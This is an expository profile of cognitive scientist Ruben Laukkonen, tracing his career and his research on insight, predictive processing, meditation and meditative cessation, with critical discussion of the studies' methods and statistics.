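# Ruben Laukkonen: from research on insight to contemplative AI

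## His career and the theory of the brain behind his work

Ruben Laukkonen is a cognitive scientist who studies sudden insight, meditation and consciousness. He has recently applied that research to artificial intelligence. He directs the Flourishing Intelligence Program at Linacre College, Oxford. The University of Oxford's page *Ruben Laukkonen* also lists him as co-director of the Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing, a fellow of Linacre and a senior researcher in the Department of Psychiatry.

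Eudaimonia is Aristotle's word for a life well lived. Researchers at the Centre distinguish it from hedonic wellbeing, meaning pleasure and the avoidance of pain, though they accept that the two are closely linked in practice, according to Linacre College's page *Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing*. They come from fields including neuroscience, philosophy, anthropology and the arts, and pay special attention to the dynamics of the brain. The Carlsberg and Pettit Foundations funded the Centre's establishment. Its founding director, Morten Kringelbach, is also a professor of neuroscience at Aarhus University in Denmark. He studies pleasure and the good life through subjects including food, music, psychedelics and meditation, according to Gresham College's *Professor Morten L. Kringelbach*.

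Laukkonen first studied the "Aha!" moment and why an idea sometimes feels true as soon as it comes to mind. He then moved on to meditation, consciousness in general, and finally AI. Since he began studying meditation, he has relied on one theory of how the brain works, predictive processing, and his later work is hard to follow without it.

### From Queensland to Oxford

Laukkonen took his bachelor's degree and doctorate at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. In his thesis, *The Phenomenology of Truth* (2018), he asks what insight experiences are for and proposes that people use the feeling of insight to decide which of their ideas to trust. An Australian Government scholarship funded his thesis research. The careers site AcademicJobs, in *ruben laukkonen*, dates the doctorate to 2019, which would fit if the university awarded the degree the year after he submitted.

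Laukkonen began working with Jason Tangen and Jonathan Schooler during this period. Tangen, a psychologist at Queensland, ran the laboratory where Laukkonen worked and helped design every study in the thesis. Schooler, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is known for research on mind-wandering, co-authored the main theoretical chapter and the experiments that test it.

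Laukkonen then moved to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam for postdoctoral research on the neuroscience of meditation. There he worked with the cognitive neuroscientist Heleen Slagter, and they published a predictive account of meditation, *From many to (n)one*, which Southern Cross University's research portal dates to September 2021. *Meditation & Predictive Processing*, a Musing Mind podcast episode about the paper, places him at the University of Amsterdam, but the host almost certainly confused the two universities. Laukkonen's papers list the Vrije Universiteit as his affiliation, and his Southern Cross University staff profile mentions an honorary fellowship at the Vrije Universiteit.

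He next worked at Southern Cross University, which has a campus on Australia's Gold Coast. The profile gives no start date, but he almost certainly did not join before 2021, because he was still a postdoctoral researcher when he recorded the podcast. By late 2024 he had taught and developed core undergraduate psychology courses and was supervising several doctoral students, according to the university's newsletter, *Southern Cross Matters*, which announced his promotion to senior lecturer. He had probably been there for some time by then.

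While at Southern Cross he also took on clinical research. The Psychedelic Society's page *Dr. Ruben Laukkonen* describes him as a chief investigator on Australia's largest psychedelic clinical trial, funded with about $4 million from the federal Medical Research Future Fund and the Peregrine Foundation. Only one trial at his university seems to match. Southern Cross University's *Healing natural disaster trauma using art and psychedelic therapies* (2024) announced a four-year study worth $3,824,461, all of it from the federal fund, for more than 200 people with post-traumatic stress disorder after the 2022 floods in northern New South Wales. Participants first join arts-based groups that teach self-compassion, and those who still have the disorder afterwards may receive MDMA-assisted therapy. The university named James Bennett-Levy as the project's chief investigator and did not mention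 Laukkonen, so the only evidence for the match is the shared funder, the similar sum and his employer.

"Largest psychedelic trial" also needs qualifying, because the budget is large for the field but most participants will not take MDMA. The MDMA stage is "much smaller" than the first, according to Southern Cross University's *Groundbreaking research to tackle climate-related PTSD in Northern Rivers seeks participants* (2025). When the university published that notice in November 2025, it was still recruiting for the compassion groups and planned the MDMA stage for 2026 to 2027. Laukkonen's other backers include the Cillo family, whose donations Oxford lists alongside the two trial funders.

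His move to Oxford can be dated more narrowly, to between April 2025 and May 2026. On 29 April 2025 he gave a talk at Linacre College, with Kringelbach as an organiser, and the Oxford Talks notice, *Building wisdom* (2025), described him as a visitor from Southern Cross. That same month, *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) gave Southern Cross as his only affiliation. In May 2026, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) instead listed him under Oxford's Department of Psychiatry and the Flourishing Intelligence Program. He held all his present Oxford posts by 13 June, when he recorded an interview for BatGap's *757. Ruben Laukkonen* (2026). AcademicJobs says he founded the programme in 2025 while still a senior lecturer in Australia. If that is right, the two jobs overlapped.

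Both papers are about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Alignment is hard because designers can usually specify only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may pursue that stand-in in harmful ways.

Shamil Chandaria, who co-wrote both papers, works at Kringelbach's Centre and at Google DeepMind. He and Laukkonen had already written a theory of consciousness with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist at University College London who devised active inference.

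### Science and meditation in parallel

Laukkonen told the Musing Mind podcast that he was about 16 when he saw the point of careful measurement, experiments and replication. He began contemplative practice at about 18 or 19, after some experiences that set him on that path, and has pursued both ever since. In his view, meditation lets researchers observe their own experience in detail and gives them new ideas about how the mind works. They can then use science to find out which of those ideas hold for other people. He admits that the two pursuits can conflict. After two weeks of pure theory before a deadline, he feels detached from his body and less able to enjoy things, so he likes to spend a day or two on meditation and bodily practices to recover.

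His background includes Zen and Theravada, which are Buddhist schools, and Advaita, a non-dual school of Hindu philosophy. Interview recollections are weak evidence for dates, but he thanks a Zen group in Brisbane in his thesis acknowledgements, so he was practising by 2018, before his first journal papers on meditation.

Jake Eaton, who interviewed Laukkonen for the magazine Asterisk, remarked that many researchers in this field keep their own practice out of their papers. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen defended writing about it. He argued that experience affects which theories a scientist finds plausible, whether or not the scientist mentions it. An impersonal style hides this influence without removing it, so he thinks the sincere course is to say where the ideas came from. He conceded that some readers will see "woo or bias", and he agreed with Eaton that such openness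 can put funding at risk. He said he would still rather be honest, and that he has found other funders who like it.

The argument seems right, but disclosure only shows readers where a bias might lie, without measuring or correcting it. Laukkonen has more reason than most to worry about this, since his own experiments show that people can have a feeling of insight about something false. He told Eaton that insight experiences, including the profound ones, are "highly fallible".

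Laukkonen says he and Chandaria worked on their theory of consciousness together, full time, for nearly a month. They started from what they most firmly believed, based on both the science and their own meditation, and kept testing each other's intuitions. After four weeks the model failed and they nearly gave up, but they then built the paper from the parts they still thought useful. It counts in their favour that their intuitions could fail. But two meditators who share a theoretical framework may well share blind spots, so their agreement is a weak check on the theory, and evidence from people with no stake in it would be a better one.

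### The predicting brain

Predictive processing starts from the problem that the brain has no direct contact with the outside world. It receives only electrical signals from the eyes, ears, skin and inner organs, and must work out from these what is going on outside. The signals are noisy, and many different scenes could produce the same pattern on the retina, so the brain can't determine what caused the signals from the input alone.

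According to the theory, the brain gets around this by using a model of the world to predict its next input. It then compares the prediction with what arrives. It has little more to do unless the two differ, in which case the difference (the *prediction error*) prompts a correction. For example, someone who climbs the same stairs every day barely notices them until a step is missing.

The brain bases its predictions on the individual's past and, through evolution, the species' past. Even basic features of vision depend on these predictions, as Laukkonen explained on the podcast. Light reaches the retina without labels for distance, curvature or the boundaries between objects, and the brain supplies all of this from what it has learned. Most versions of the theory arrange the predictions in a hierarchy. Low levels predict simple features such as edges and tones over fractions of a second,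 and higher levels predict objects, people and plans over much longer spans. Predictions pass down the hierarchy and errors pass up. Laukkonen and Slagter say the brain also predicts the self, which is why the theory is so relevant to meditation.

A person can reduce a prediction error in two ways. If she expects to be warm but feels cold, she can revise the expectation and conclude that the room is cold, which is perception. She can also put on a coat to make the expectation come true, which is action. Active inference, Friston's mathematical framework, treats perception and action as the same process of reducing prediction error.

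A more general idea, the free energy principle, lies behind it. A living thing has to maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it must stay within the small range of conditions it can survive. A fish, for example, must stay in water. In Friston's terms, it must avoid sensory states that are surprising for a creature of its kind. An organism cannot calculate this surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its input. It can calculate *free energy*, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, so reducing free energy also limits surprise. Under common simplifying assumptions, free energy amounts to prediction error, with each error weighted by how reliable it is.

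Laukkonen tends to use the three names interchangeably, but the theories differ in scope. Predictive processing is about brains, active inference adds action, and the free energy principle is supposed to cover anything that keeps itself in existence. None of them implies that the brain's model is true. Laukkonen says explicitly that reducing error gives an organism a model that is good enough to keep it alive but not necessarily accurate.

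The weighting is the part that matters most for his work. A *prior* is what the system expects before new evidence comes in. *Precision* is the confidence it gives to a prior or to a signal; statisticians define it as one divided by the variance. In the simplest case, where both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best way to combine the two is a weighted average:

estimate = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

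If a prior of 10 has a precision of 4 and a signal of 20 has a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 5, or 12. Although the signal is far from what the system expected, the estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards it because the system has little confidence in it. If the system trusts the same signal more, giving it a precision of 4, the estimate becomes (4 × 10 + 4 × 20) / 8, or 15.

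The estimate also reaches 15 if the signal's precision stays at 1 and the prior's falls from 4 to 1, because the sum is then (10 + 20) / 2. Precisions add up when prior and signal combine, so the first 15 has a precision of 8 and the second a precision of only 2. A system that loosens its expectations can therefore reach the same conclusion as one that trusts its senses more, but the next signal will change that conclusion more easily. Laukkonen uses both mechanisms. He describes concentration on the breath as raising the precision of one signal at the expense of the rest, and psychedelics as relaxing priors. At the other extreme, the original signal would move a prior with a precision of 99 only from 10 to 10.1. He and his colleagues later hoped to keep this kind of rigidity out of AI systems.

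The same arithmetic exposes a weakness in the framework. With a prior of 10 and a signal of 20, a theorist can get any estimate in between by choosing the right precisions, and one who chooses them after seeing the result can explain whatever happened. Laukkonen told Eaton that the framework tracks experience much better than other overarching models of the mind, and he pointed to its use on everything from vision to emotion. It may apply so widely partly because theorists can adjust the precisions to fit. The remedy is to fix the precisions in advance. Experimenters can do this in simple perceptual tasks, for instance by blurring an image by a known amount and checking whether people rely more on their expectations, as the rule predicts. Researchers who study meditation can't alter a person's sense of self by a known amount, so they have to infer precision from indirect brain measures or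 from the reports they are trying to explain.

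## Insight as a signal that an idea is true

Occasionally, an idea comes with a sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty before the person has checked it. In his thesis, Laukkonen argued that this feeling guides which ideas people trust. Some psychologists had treated it as merely a reaction to finding a solution, with no effect on what people do next.

### The Eureka heuristic

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen argue in *The Eureka Heuristic* that the feeling of insight works as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer.

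The argument starts from the fact that much of problem solving happens outside awareness. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two ropes that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When they were close to giving up, he casually set one rope swinging. Soon afterwards they tended to think of tying an object to a rope and swinging it, but they told him that the idea had just dawned on them. People who can't see how they reached an answer can't retrace their steps to check it, and checking from scratch is slow. The mathematician Yitang Zhang knew at once that his idea about prime numbers would work, but he needed several months to verify it.

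The next premise is that the feeling of insight tends to accompany correct ideas. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues gave people four kinds of puzzle and found that answers that came with an "Aha!" were more often right than those that didn't, in some cases nearly twice as often. Laukkonen's explanation is that the feeling reflects how well a new idea fits what the person already knows, much as a chess master senses a good move without working it out. If so, the feeling can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

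For insight to work as a signal, people must also treat the feeling as evidence. Sonya Dougal and Schooler found in 2007 that people who had just solved an anagram were more likely to believe they had seen the word on an earlier list, even when they had not. They seemed to mistake the feeling of solving the anagram for the feeling of remembering the word.

Relying on insight is therefore usually efficient but sometimes wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be true solely because it came with a feeling of insight. Their example is John Nash, the mathematician and Nobel laureate, who had schizophrenia and believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When asked why he believed this, he said these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

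The premises support a claim about how people use the feeling of insight better than a claim about its purpose. A feeling can be informative, and people can rely on it, even if informing them is not its purpose. The experiments below test only how people use the feeling.

### Separating the feeling from the solving, and from confidence

Psychologists traditionally studied insight through misleading problems. In one example from the thesis, a basketball team wins 78–42, but not one man on the team scores a point. People get stuck if they assume the players are men, and find the answer when they drop that assumption. This change of interpretation is called restructuring. In an early experiment, Laukkonen had people stare for 90 seconds at a Necker cube, a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations. They then solved more of these problems than they did after watching two unambiguous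 cubes alternate, perhaps because the conflict between the two orientations had prepared them to change interpretations.

But restructuring and the feeling of insight don't always occur together. Even the best insight problems produce the feeling only about half the time, while anagrams and magic tricks produce it too. Hardly anyone feels it when working out 46 × 83, where they can follow every step. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, a review of whether conscious experience matches the underlying mental process, presents the Eureka heuristic as a theory that keeps the two separate. Laukkonen therefore asked people about their experience after each problem rather than inferring it from the type of problem.

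Confidence is harder to separate from insight. People who report an insight after giving an answer have had time to judge the answer, so the report may only reflect how sure they have become. Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues, in *Getting a grip on insight* (2021), tried to record the insight before this judgement with a dynamometer, which measured grip strength ten times a second. According to the thesis, 60 students each tackled 30 problems: ten that call for restructuring, ten that can be solved by step-by-step analysis and ten word associations, such as finding the word that goes with *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake* (*cheese*). The students squeezed harder as they felt closer to a solution, then gave a full-strength squeeze if the answer came with an insight or relaxed their grip if it didn't.

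The thesis reports its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here each participant has two averages, one for answers with insight and one for answers without, and the standard deviation is that of the gap between them across participants. If accuracy were 20 points higher with insight on average, and the standard deviation of that gap were also 20 points, d would be 1.

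Reported insights were associated with more accurate answers (d = 1.64), as were full-strength squeezes (d = 1.21). The squeeze predicted accuracy on word associations (0.95) and restructuring problems (0.6) but not on analytic problems. Laukkonen had expected this difference, because people who can follow their own reasoning don't need a feeling to judge whether it is right. Participants also squeezed harder for stronger insights without being told to, and answers given with harder squeezes were slightly more likely to be correct.

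So later reflection can't explain the link between insight and accuracy, but instant confidence still could. The same squeezes predicted how confident people said they were afterwards (d = 1.62), and the experiment can't show whether the insight is more than a sudden rise in confidence.

A second experiment in the thesis used more everyday tasks, asking eighty students to name famous faces, clips of popular songs and common smells. When they answered quickly, they were right 91% of the time, with or without an insight. When they answered slowly, they were right 73% of the time with an insight and 60% without (d = 0.51). This fits the idea that the feeling is useful only under uncertainty, though Laukkonen based the cutoff between quick and slow answers on a pilot with three people.

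### Making unrelated claims feel true

Laukkonen recalled in Dolan's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity* (2022) that in lively arguments he was often willing to consider a colleague's view only after it triggered an "Aha!". This suggested a test of whether the feeling itself changes belief. If it does, an insight about one thing should make people more willing to believe something else.

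In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested whether the feeling of insight from solving an anagram makes a claim seem truer. They recruited 300 people online. One item read "There are more than 100,000 craters on the …", with the letters *nomo* underneath. Participants had 20 seconds to find *moon* before the computer supplied it. They then rated the whole claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and said whether they had felt an insight. Unscrambling *moon* is no evidence about the number of craters, so if the feeling of insight raises a participant's rating, they have wrongly attached that feeling to the claim instead of the anagram.

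People rated claims as truer when they solved the anagram (d = 0.61) and when they reported an insight (d = 0.63). Solving raised belief in both true and false claims. Among solved anagrams, ratings averaged 7.2 with an insight and 6.3 without. These comparisons come from only 69 people, because the other two groups saw no anagrams. The three groups' overall ratings did not differ reliably.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, using claims that nobody can settle, such as "Free will is a powerful *oinliusl*" (illusion). They recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans and found the effect in both. In points on the rating scale, the effect was about as large as before (0.9 in the first study, then 1.0 and 0.8). For solved anagrams, d was 0.23, compared with 0.32 in the earlier study, mainly because in the later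 work the researchers divided by the spread of individual ratings, which is wide.

A more serious problem is that researchers can't assign insights at random, so these comparisons depend on who happened to have one. A person who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the word *illusion* faster, enjoy the moment of insight and rate the claim highly, even if the insight didn't affect the rating. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the most believable claims did not produce more insights on average, but that doesn't rule out people having more insights on the claims they personally already believed.

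In their second experiment, some people solved the anagram on its own and saw the claim ten seconds later. For them, insight no longer affected belief. The researchers concluded that the feeling must coincide with the claim for insight to have an effect. But the rival explanation predicts the same result, because people's opinion of a claim can't help them solve an anagram before they have seen the claim. Among solved anagrams, the predicted difference between the immediate and delayed conditions was also not statistically significant.

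Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. Those who solved anagrams inside the claims gave an average rating of 6.9, against about 6 in each of the other three groups. Unscrambling part of a claim therefore seems to make it more believable, although the researchers analysed only 676 of their 1,564 recruits. The effect could come from the insight or from something else about the task, such as fluency. Fluency is the ease with which the mind handles information, and it is known to make statements seem truer. Laukkonen doubts that fluency explains the effect, because everybody eventually saw the completed claim, but he conceded in the thesis that an answer people find for themselves might be easier to process than one they are given.

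### Producing false insights

A false insight is a wrong answer that comes with the full experience of insight. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce them deliberately. They gave 150 students lists of ten related words to memorise, such as *flowerpot*, *shovel* and *seedling*. The students then tried to solve four anagrams, one of which used the letters of *endanger*, arranged to look like *gardener*. GANDENER, for example, differs from *gardener* by a single letter. Someone with gardens in mind is likely to see *gardener*, feel a sense of insight and stop looking.

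The traps led to false insights on 37% of trials, compared with 7 to 9% for the other anagrams. The second experiment, with 150 people online, showed that the trap needs both a related word list and a misleading arrangement. The rate was 24% with both, 12% with only the list, 7% with only the arrangement and 9% with neither.

This supports the idea that insight reflects a fit with what is in the mind at the time, whether or not it is relevant. The feeling also offers little help in spotting the mistake. On a ten-point scale, people rated their false insights at an average of 5.8 and their correct ones at 6.1 in the first experiment, and at 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. These differences are real but far too small for anyone to use to judge a single idea.

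### Insight as a jump in precision

The heuristic describes what people do with insight but not how the brain produces it. *Insight and the Selection of Ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) uses active inference to explain how insight arises, and it explains the content of an insight separately from the feeling that comes with it.

The content comes from simplifying what the brain already believes. In this framework a good model of the world fits the evidence without being needlessly complicated, so its score is roughly

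score = fit to the evidence − complexity

Suppose one model scores 10 for fit and 6 for complexity, and another scores 9 and 2. Subtracting complexity from fit gives 4 and 7, so the simpler model is better despite fitting slightly less well. A brain can therefore improve its model without new evidence by dropping assumptions, a process statisticians call Bayesian model reduction. This would explain why ideas come to people on buses and in bed. In the basketball puzzle, the assumption to drop is that the players are men. The conscious levels of the hierarchy had not predicted the revised model, so it reaches them as a large prediction error, and the person has a new idea.

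The feeling comes from the precision the brain gives to that error. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that dopamine raises this precision, and that people experience the rise as pleasure, confidence and a sudden pull on their attention. Because the brain sets this precision using its own judgment, it can give a wrong idea as much weight as a right one.

The account offers a single explanation for the findings, but none of the experiments above measured dopamine or precision. Researchers could test it more directly by altering dopamine with a drug and checking whether insights become stronger without becoming more accurate.

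Laukkonen and his co-authors have since extended the theory to psychedelics. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that drugs such as psilocybin and LSD relax prior beliefs, so people have many insights and a strong sense of revelation, but nothing selects the accurate ones. Normally a new idea has to fit with a great deal of established knowledge before it feels right, so far more ideas can feel right when that knowledge is loosened.

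It is less obvious why insights on psychedelics should feel so certain, since loosened priors lead to less precise conclusions. One possible answer is that people feel the proportional increase in precision rather than its final level. When a prior with a precision of 4 meets a signal with a precision of 4, precision doubles to 8. If the prior has loosened to 1, the same signal raises precision fivefold, from 1 to 5, but the belief still ends up less secure. It remains to be shown whether insights on psychedelics are less accurate. Ideally, a study would give people problems with known answers on a psychedelic and on a placebo. However, many of the insights people value most from these drugs concern their own lives, where there is no answer to check against.

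### How often insights are right

Laukkonen has said that insights are correct 80 to 90% of the time in most problem conditions. His own data are more mixed. In the identification experiment, quick answers were right 91% of the time both with and without insight, while slow answers with insight were right 73% of the time. For smells, participants reported insights on 58% of their answers, but only 28% of their answers were right. If both figures cover the same answers, as the thesis implies, more than half of the insights about smells were wrong.

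In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) asked people to work out how magic tricks were done. They found that 37% of the wrong explanations came with an insight, which doesn't mean that 37% of insights were wrong. Correct insights were stronger and more pleasant than false ones, but the results led Danek and Wiley to doubt that an "Aha!" definitively signals a true insight.

Laukkonen himself has urged caution. When Amory Danek and Carola Salvi argued in *Moment of Truth* that "Aha!" experiences are correct, he joined Margaret Webb and two others in a 2019 commentary that put the word "perceived" before "truth". Grimmer and colleagues cite the commentary for the point that wrong knowledge will produce wrong insights. In a later book chapter, *The Adaptive Function of Insight*, Laukkonen concludes that insight is "adaptive on average but error prone".

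The basic link between insight and accuracy is nonetheless well supported. Several laboratories have found it using different puzzles, and a similar link appears in learning. *Now I Get It!* reports an experiment in which more than half of the participants had a Eureka moment while studying an unfamiliar mathematical concept. Those participants understood the concept more accurately than the rest.

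All of these tasks have a right answer. McGuinness and colleagues looked at what happens without one, by reanalysing the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. The participants had rated their best idea each day for two weeks, then rated the same ideas again six months later. On a seven-point scale for creativity, the writers' average rating of their "Aha!" ideas fell from 5.1 to 4.6, while the physicists' rose from 4.0 to 4.5. The study is not fully independent, since Schooler is an author.

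Writers and physicists differ in many ways, so the researchers also gave 100 people both kinds of task. On word associations, the strength of an insight correlated with accuracy at 0.59 on average. When the same people thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can or a cardboard box, the strength of an insight correlated with independent judges' scores at only 0.16. Stronger insights raised people's ratings of their own ideas more than three times as much as they raised the judges' ratings. Beliefs about free will or how to live can't be checked against a correct answer either, so the accuracy of insights on word puzzles is weak evidence for trusting insights about those beliefs.

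## Meditation and consciousness as prediction

After his doctorate, Laukkonen moved from studying how people come to trust new beliefs to studying practices that loosen existing ones. In Amsterdam, he and Slagter worked on what they call deconstructive meditation, in which people examine and let go of the habits that shape ordinary experience, including the sense of being a self. In *From many to (n)one* (2021), they argue that this practice gradually reduces the brain's predictions about anything beyond the present moment. They propose that if a meditator goes far enough, all conceptual thought falls away, leaving what they call pure awareness.

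### From the breath to pure awareness

The theory relies on *counterfactual depth*, meaning how far the mind models what is not present. Memories, plans, daydreams and thoughts about what would have happened if one had acted differently all have it. The possibilities multiply as the mind looks further ahead. With three options at each step, looking one step ahead gives three possible futures, and looking four steps ahead gives 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). On the Musing Mind podcast, Laukkonen compared meditation to pruning this tree of possibilities.

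Suppose a woman meditating the evening before a job interview keeps rehearsing answers, remembering her last interview and imagining life without the job. These thoughts might carry 80% of the weight in her experience, while her breath and the sounds of the street carry 10% each.

She starts with focused attention, returning to her breath whenever her mind wanders. Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues explain in *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (2023) that this gives the breath high precision, leaving less for everything else. If the breath now carries 80% of the weight and thoughts of the interview only 10%, those thoughts arise less often, much as a person absorbed in a book stops noticing her shirt.

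She then switches to open monitoring and stops favouring the breath. Thoughts, breath and sounds now each carry a third of the weight, so none stands out. She may notice the thought "I'll fail" without then spending an hour planning.

In non-dual practice, a meditator stops anticipating even the next moment. This affects her sense of self because anticipation usually involves one. When she sees a teacup, for example, her brain anticipates how lifting it would feel, and so represents her as the cause of those sensations. Without anticipation, that representation is unnecessary, and the division between observer and observed disappears. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that what remains is the brain's representation of its own wakefulness.

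This account is ambiguous because the percentages are only relative weights. They have to add up to 100%, but the precision of the breath can rise without the precision of anything else falling. In open monitoring, the weights could therefore become equal because every signal is faint or because every signal is vivid, and these would presumably be very different experiences. Laukkonen and colleagues say the precision is "relatively low", but equal weights alone don't imply that.

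### Testing the three stages

The 2021 paper is a theoretical review with no new experiments. Laukkonen and Slagter consider the existing evidence consistent with their account and call for more rigorous tests. They thank an anonymous colleague who contributed to the ideas but believes the paper misrepresents them.

One of the better tests, published by Trautwein and colleagues in 2024, concerns the last stage. Bownds (2026) describes it in *When the Self Dissolves, the Precuneus Goes Quiet*, a blog post whose text came from an AI model. In the study, 46 long-term meditators alternated between dissolving and deliberately maintaining the boundary between themselves and the world while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. They meditated in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions can't simply come from meditating rather than resting.

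When participants dissolved the boundary, fast "beta" waves weakened, including in a region near the midline at the back of the brain. The change in that region appeared only in people who, in detailed interviews, described the most complete loss of self. Scores on a standard questionnaire barely correlated with what people said in the interviews (0.06), which casts doubt on older studies that used such questionnaires to decide who had reached a non-dual state.

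This is good evidence that a specific brain change accompanies the loss of self-boundaries, but weaker evidence that the change is a loss of prediction. The second claim relies on some theorists' view that beta waves carry predictions down the hierarchy, an explanation Trautwein's team offered only as speculation. The experiment also compared two versions of one practice, so it can't show that the three styles lie on a single scale. Bownds points out that the experts in studies that do compare the styles usually already think of their practice in those categories.

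A more direct test would measure how far ahead the brain predicts in each style of meditation. Researchers could play sounds with both short and long patterns, then check whether meditators stop responding to breaks in the long patterns before they stop responding to breaks in the short ones. Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, including Laukkonen and Slagter, did something similar with short patterns in *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025).

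The researchers recorded ten experienced meditators on a ten-day retreat using EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The meditators alternated between mindfulness of breathing and jhāna, a practice of deepening absorption in which the senses seem to fade. While meditating, they heard sequences of five vowels such as A-O-A-O-A, with an occasional A-O-A-O-O. The brain normally responds to the unexpected last vowel even when a person is busy with something else, and neuroscientists often interpret this response as a prediction error.

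The researchers had expected a weaker response during jhāna because the senses fade, but it was stronger. This fits poorly with the idea that absorption reduces the precision of everything except its object, since the vowels should then have been given less weight. It fits better with the idea of counterfactual depth, because predictions about the next second could survive, or even sharpen, while thoughts about next month disappear.

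The study mainly tested whether jhāna moves the brain towards *criticality*, a state between order and chaos that combines stability with flexibility. The researchers concluded that it does, because the EEG signal was more varied but less chaotic during jhāna. Nautilus' *Inside the Brains of Monks Who Have Meditated for 15000 Hours* includes a researcher's account of *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, a study of monks in which focused attention seemed to move the brain away from criticality and open monitoring moved it closer. Jhāna is a form of focused attention, so the results conflict unless deep absorption differs from ordinary concentration. Mago and colleagues suspect that it does, but ten people are too few to settle the matter.

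### Losing consciousness on purpose

Some advanced meditators report going beyond pure awareness and losing consciousness. A brief cessation, or *nirodha*, lasts a few seconds or less and can happen spontaneously. In *nirodha samapatti*, the meditator deliberately loses consciousness for a longer, chosen period, which Buddhist texts say can last up to seven days. Laukkonen told the interview series Buddha at the Gas Pump that it is like giving oneself a general anaesthetic. People say that no time seems to have passed and that they emerge with unusual clarity.

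As evidence, Laukkonen and colleagues reported preliminary EEG results from two studies, each of a single meditator. In the first, Matthew Sacchet and Avijit Chowdhury analysed 37 brief cessations. The researchers used the meditator's own assessments of his experience to decide which episodes to analyse. The Russian site Vechnaya Molodost (2023) identifies him as Daniel Ingram, who was also an author of the research. In the second study, Laukkonen and others compared a long cessation by Delson Armstrong with rest and a nap.

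They measured synchrony between brain regions with the *phase lag index*, which shows how consistently the waves in one region run ahead of those in another:

phase lag index = |samples ahead − samples behind| / total samples

If one region leads in 90 of 100 samples and trails in 10, the index is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. If it leads in half and trails in half, the index is 0. The researchers looked at alpha waves, which repeat about ten times a second. Ingram's alpha synchrony began to fall about 20 seconds before a cessation, was lowest immediately afterwards and took about 40 seconds to recover. van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) later published this analysis in full in *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*. Armstrong's alpha synchrony was also lower during cessation than during rest or the nap.

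Propofol and ketamine reduce the same index when they cause unconsciousness. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore suggest that in cessation the brain stops binding the parts of experience together. However, Ingram's alpha waves also weakened. Weaker waves are harder to time accurately, which can lower the index even if communication between brain regions hasn't changed. Laukkonen is also cautious about interpreting alpha power, because it changes during many tasks.

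Researchers have since recorded five meditators in extended cessation. Alpha power fell again, but brain activity tended to become more complex, whereas it becomes less complex in sleep and under anaesthesia. The resemblance to propofol is therefore only partial. Laukkonen mentioned a finding of this kind from Sacchet's laboratory as one way cessation differs from anaesthesia.

Armstrong had planned to stay in cessation for 90 minutes. The researchers saw no eye or body movements until about the 90-minute mark, when his heart rate rose by ten beats a minute and his eyes began to move. He opened them after 104 minutes. Anecdotes about other practitioners describe the body cooling and the breath becoming almost imperceptible, but the researchers saw neither change in Armstrong.

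None of this proves that he was unconscious. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, a later brain-imaging study, also relied on what people reported afterwards to judge that consciousness was absent. Someone who had experiences but formed no memory of them would report the same gap. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for signs of awareness during the gap itself, using methods from research on coma patients, such as playing the person's name and measuring the brain's response.

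In 2023, Laukkonen and his colleagues proposed that cessation occurs when the meditator finally lets go of the expectation of being awake. In the BatGap interview, recorded in 2026, he offered another explanation, which he said was speculative. In this account, meditation repeatedly exposes the brain's model of reality to the present moment and to evidence that the self is not permanent. Errors build up until the model collapses. The brain then rebuilds it in a different form, which he compared to restarting a computer to install new software.

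The two accounts don't fit together easily. The brain weights each error by its precision, so an error of 10 counts as 40 at a precision of 4 but only as 5 at a precision of 0.5. If advanced practice lowers precision throughout the brain, errors should be less likely to overwhelm the model. Laukkonen could reply that errors build up where precision stays high, perhaps in beliefs about the self, but he would need to say which errors these are and how to measure them.

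His idea about what happens after cessation is easier to test. If cessation resets the precision of deep beliefs, people should rely less on expectations for a while. They should be less susceptible to some visual illusions, switch tasks more easily and do better on problems that require restructuring, like those Laukkonen used in Queensland.

Laukkonen regrets that people take his interest in cessation as a claim about spiritual attainment. "I don't equate it with enlightenment," he told Buddha at the Gas Pump, adding that people can have these experiences and still behave badly. He tends to think cessation is an important stepping stone, but he values cessation itself less than the change in outlook that follows and the wisdom and compassion this change may bring.

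### A model that knows it exists

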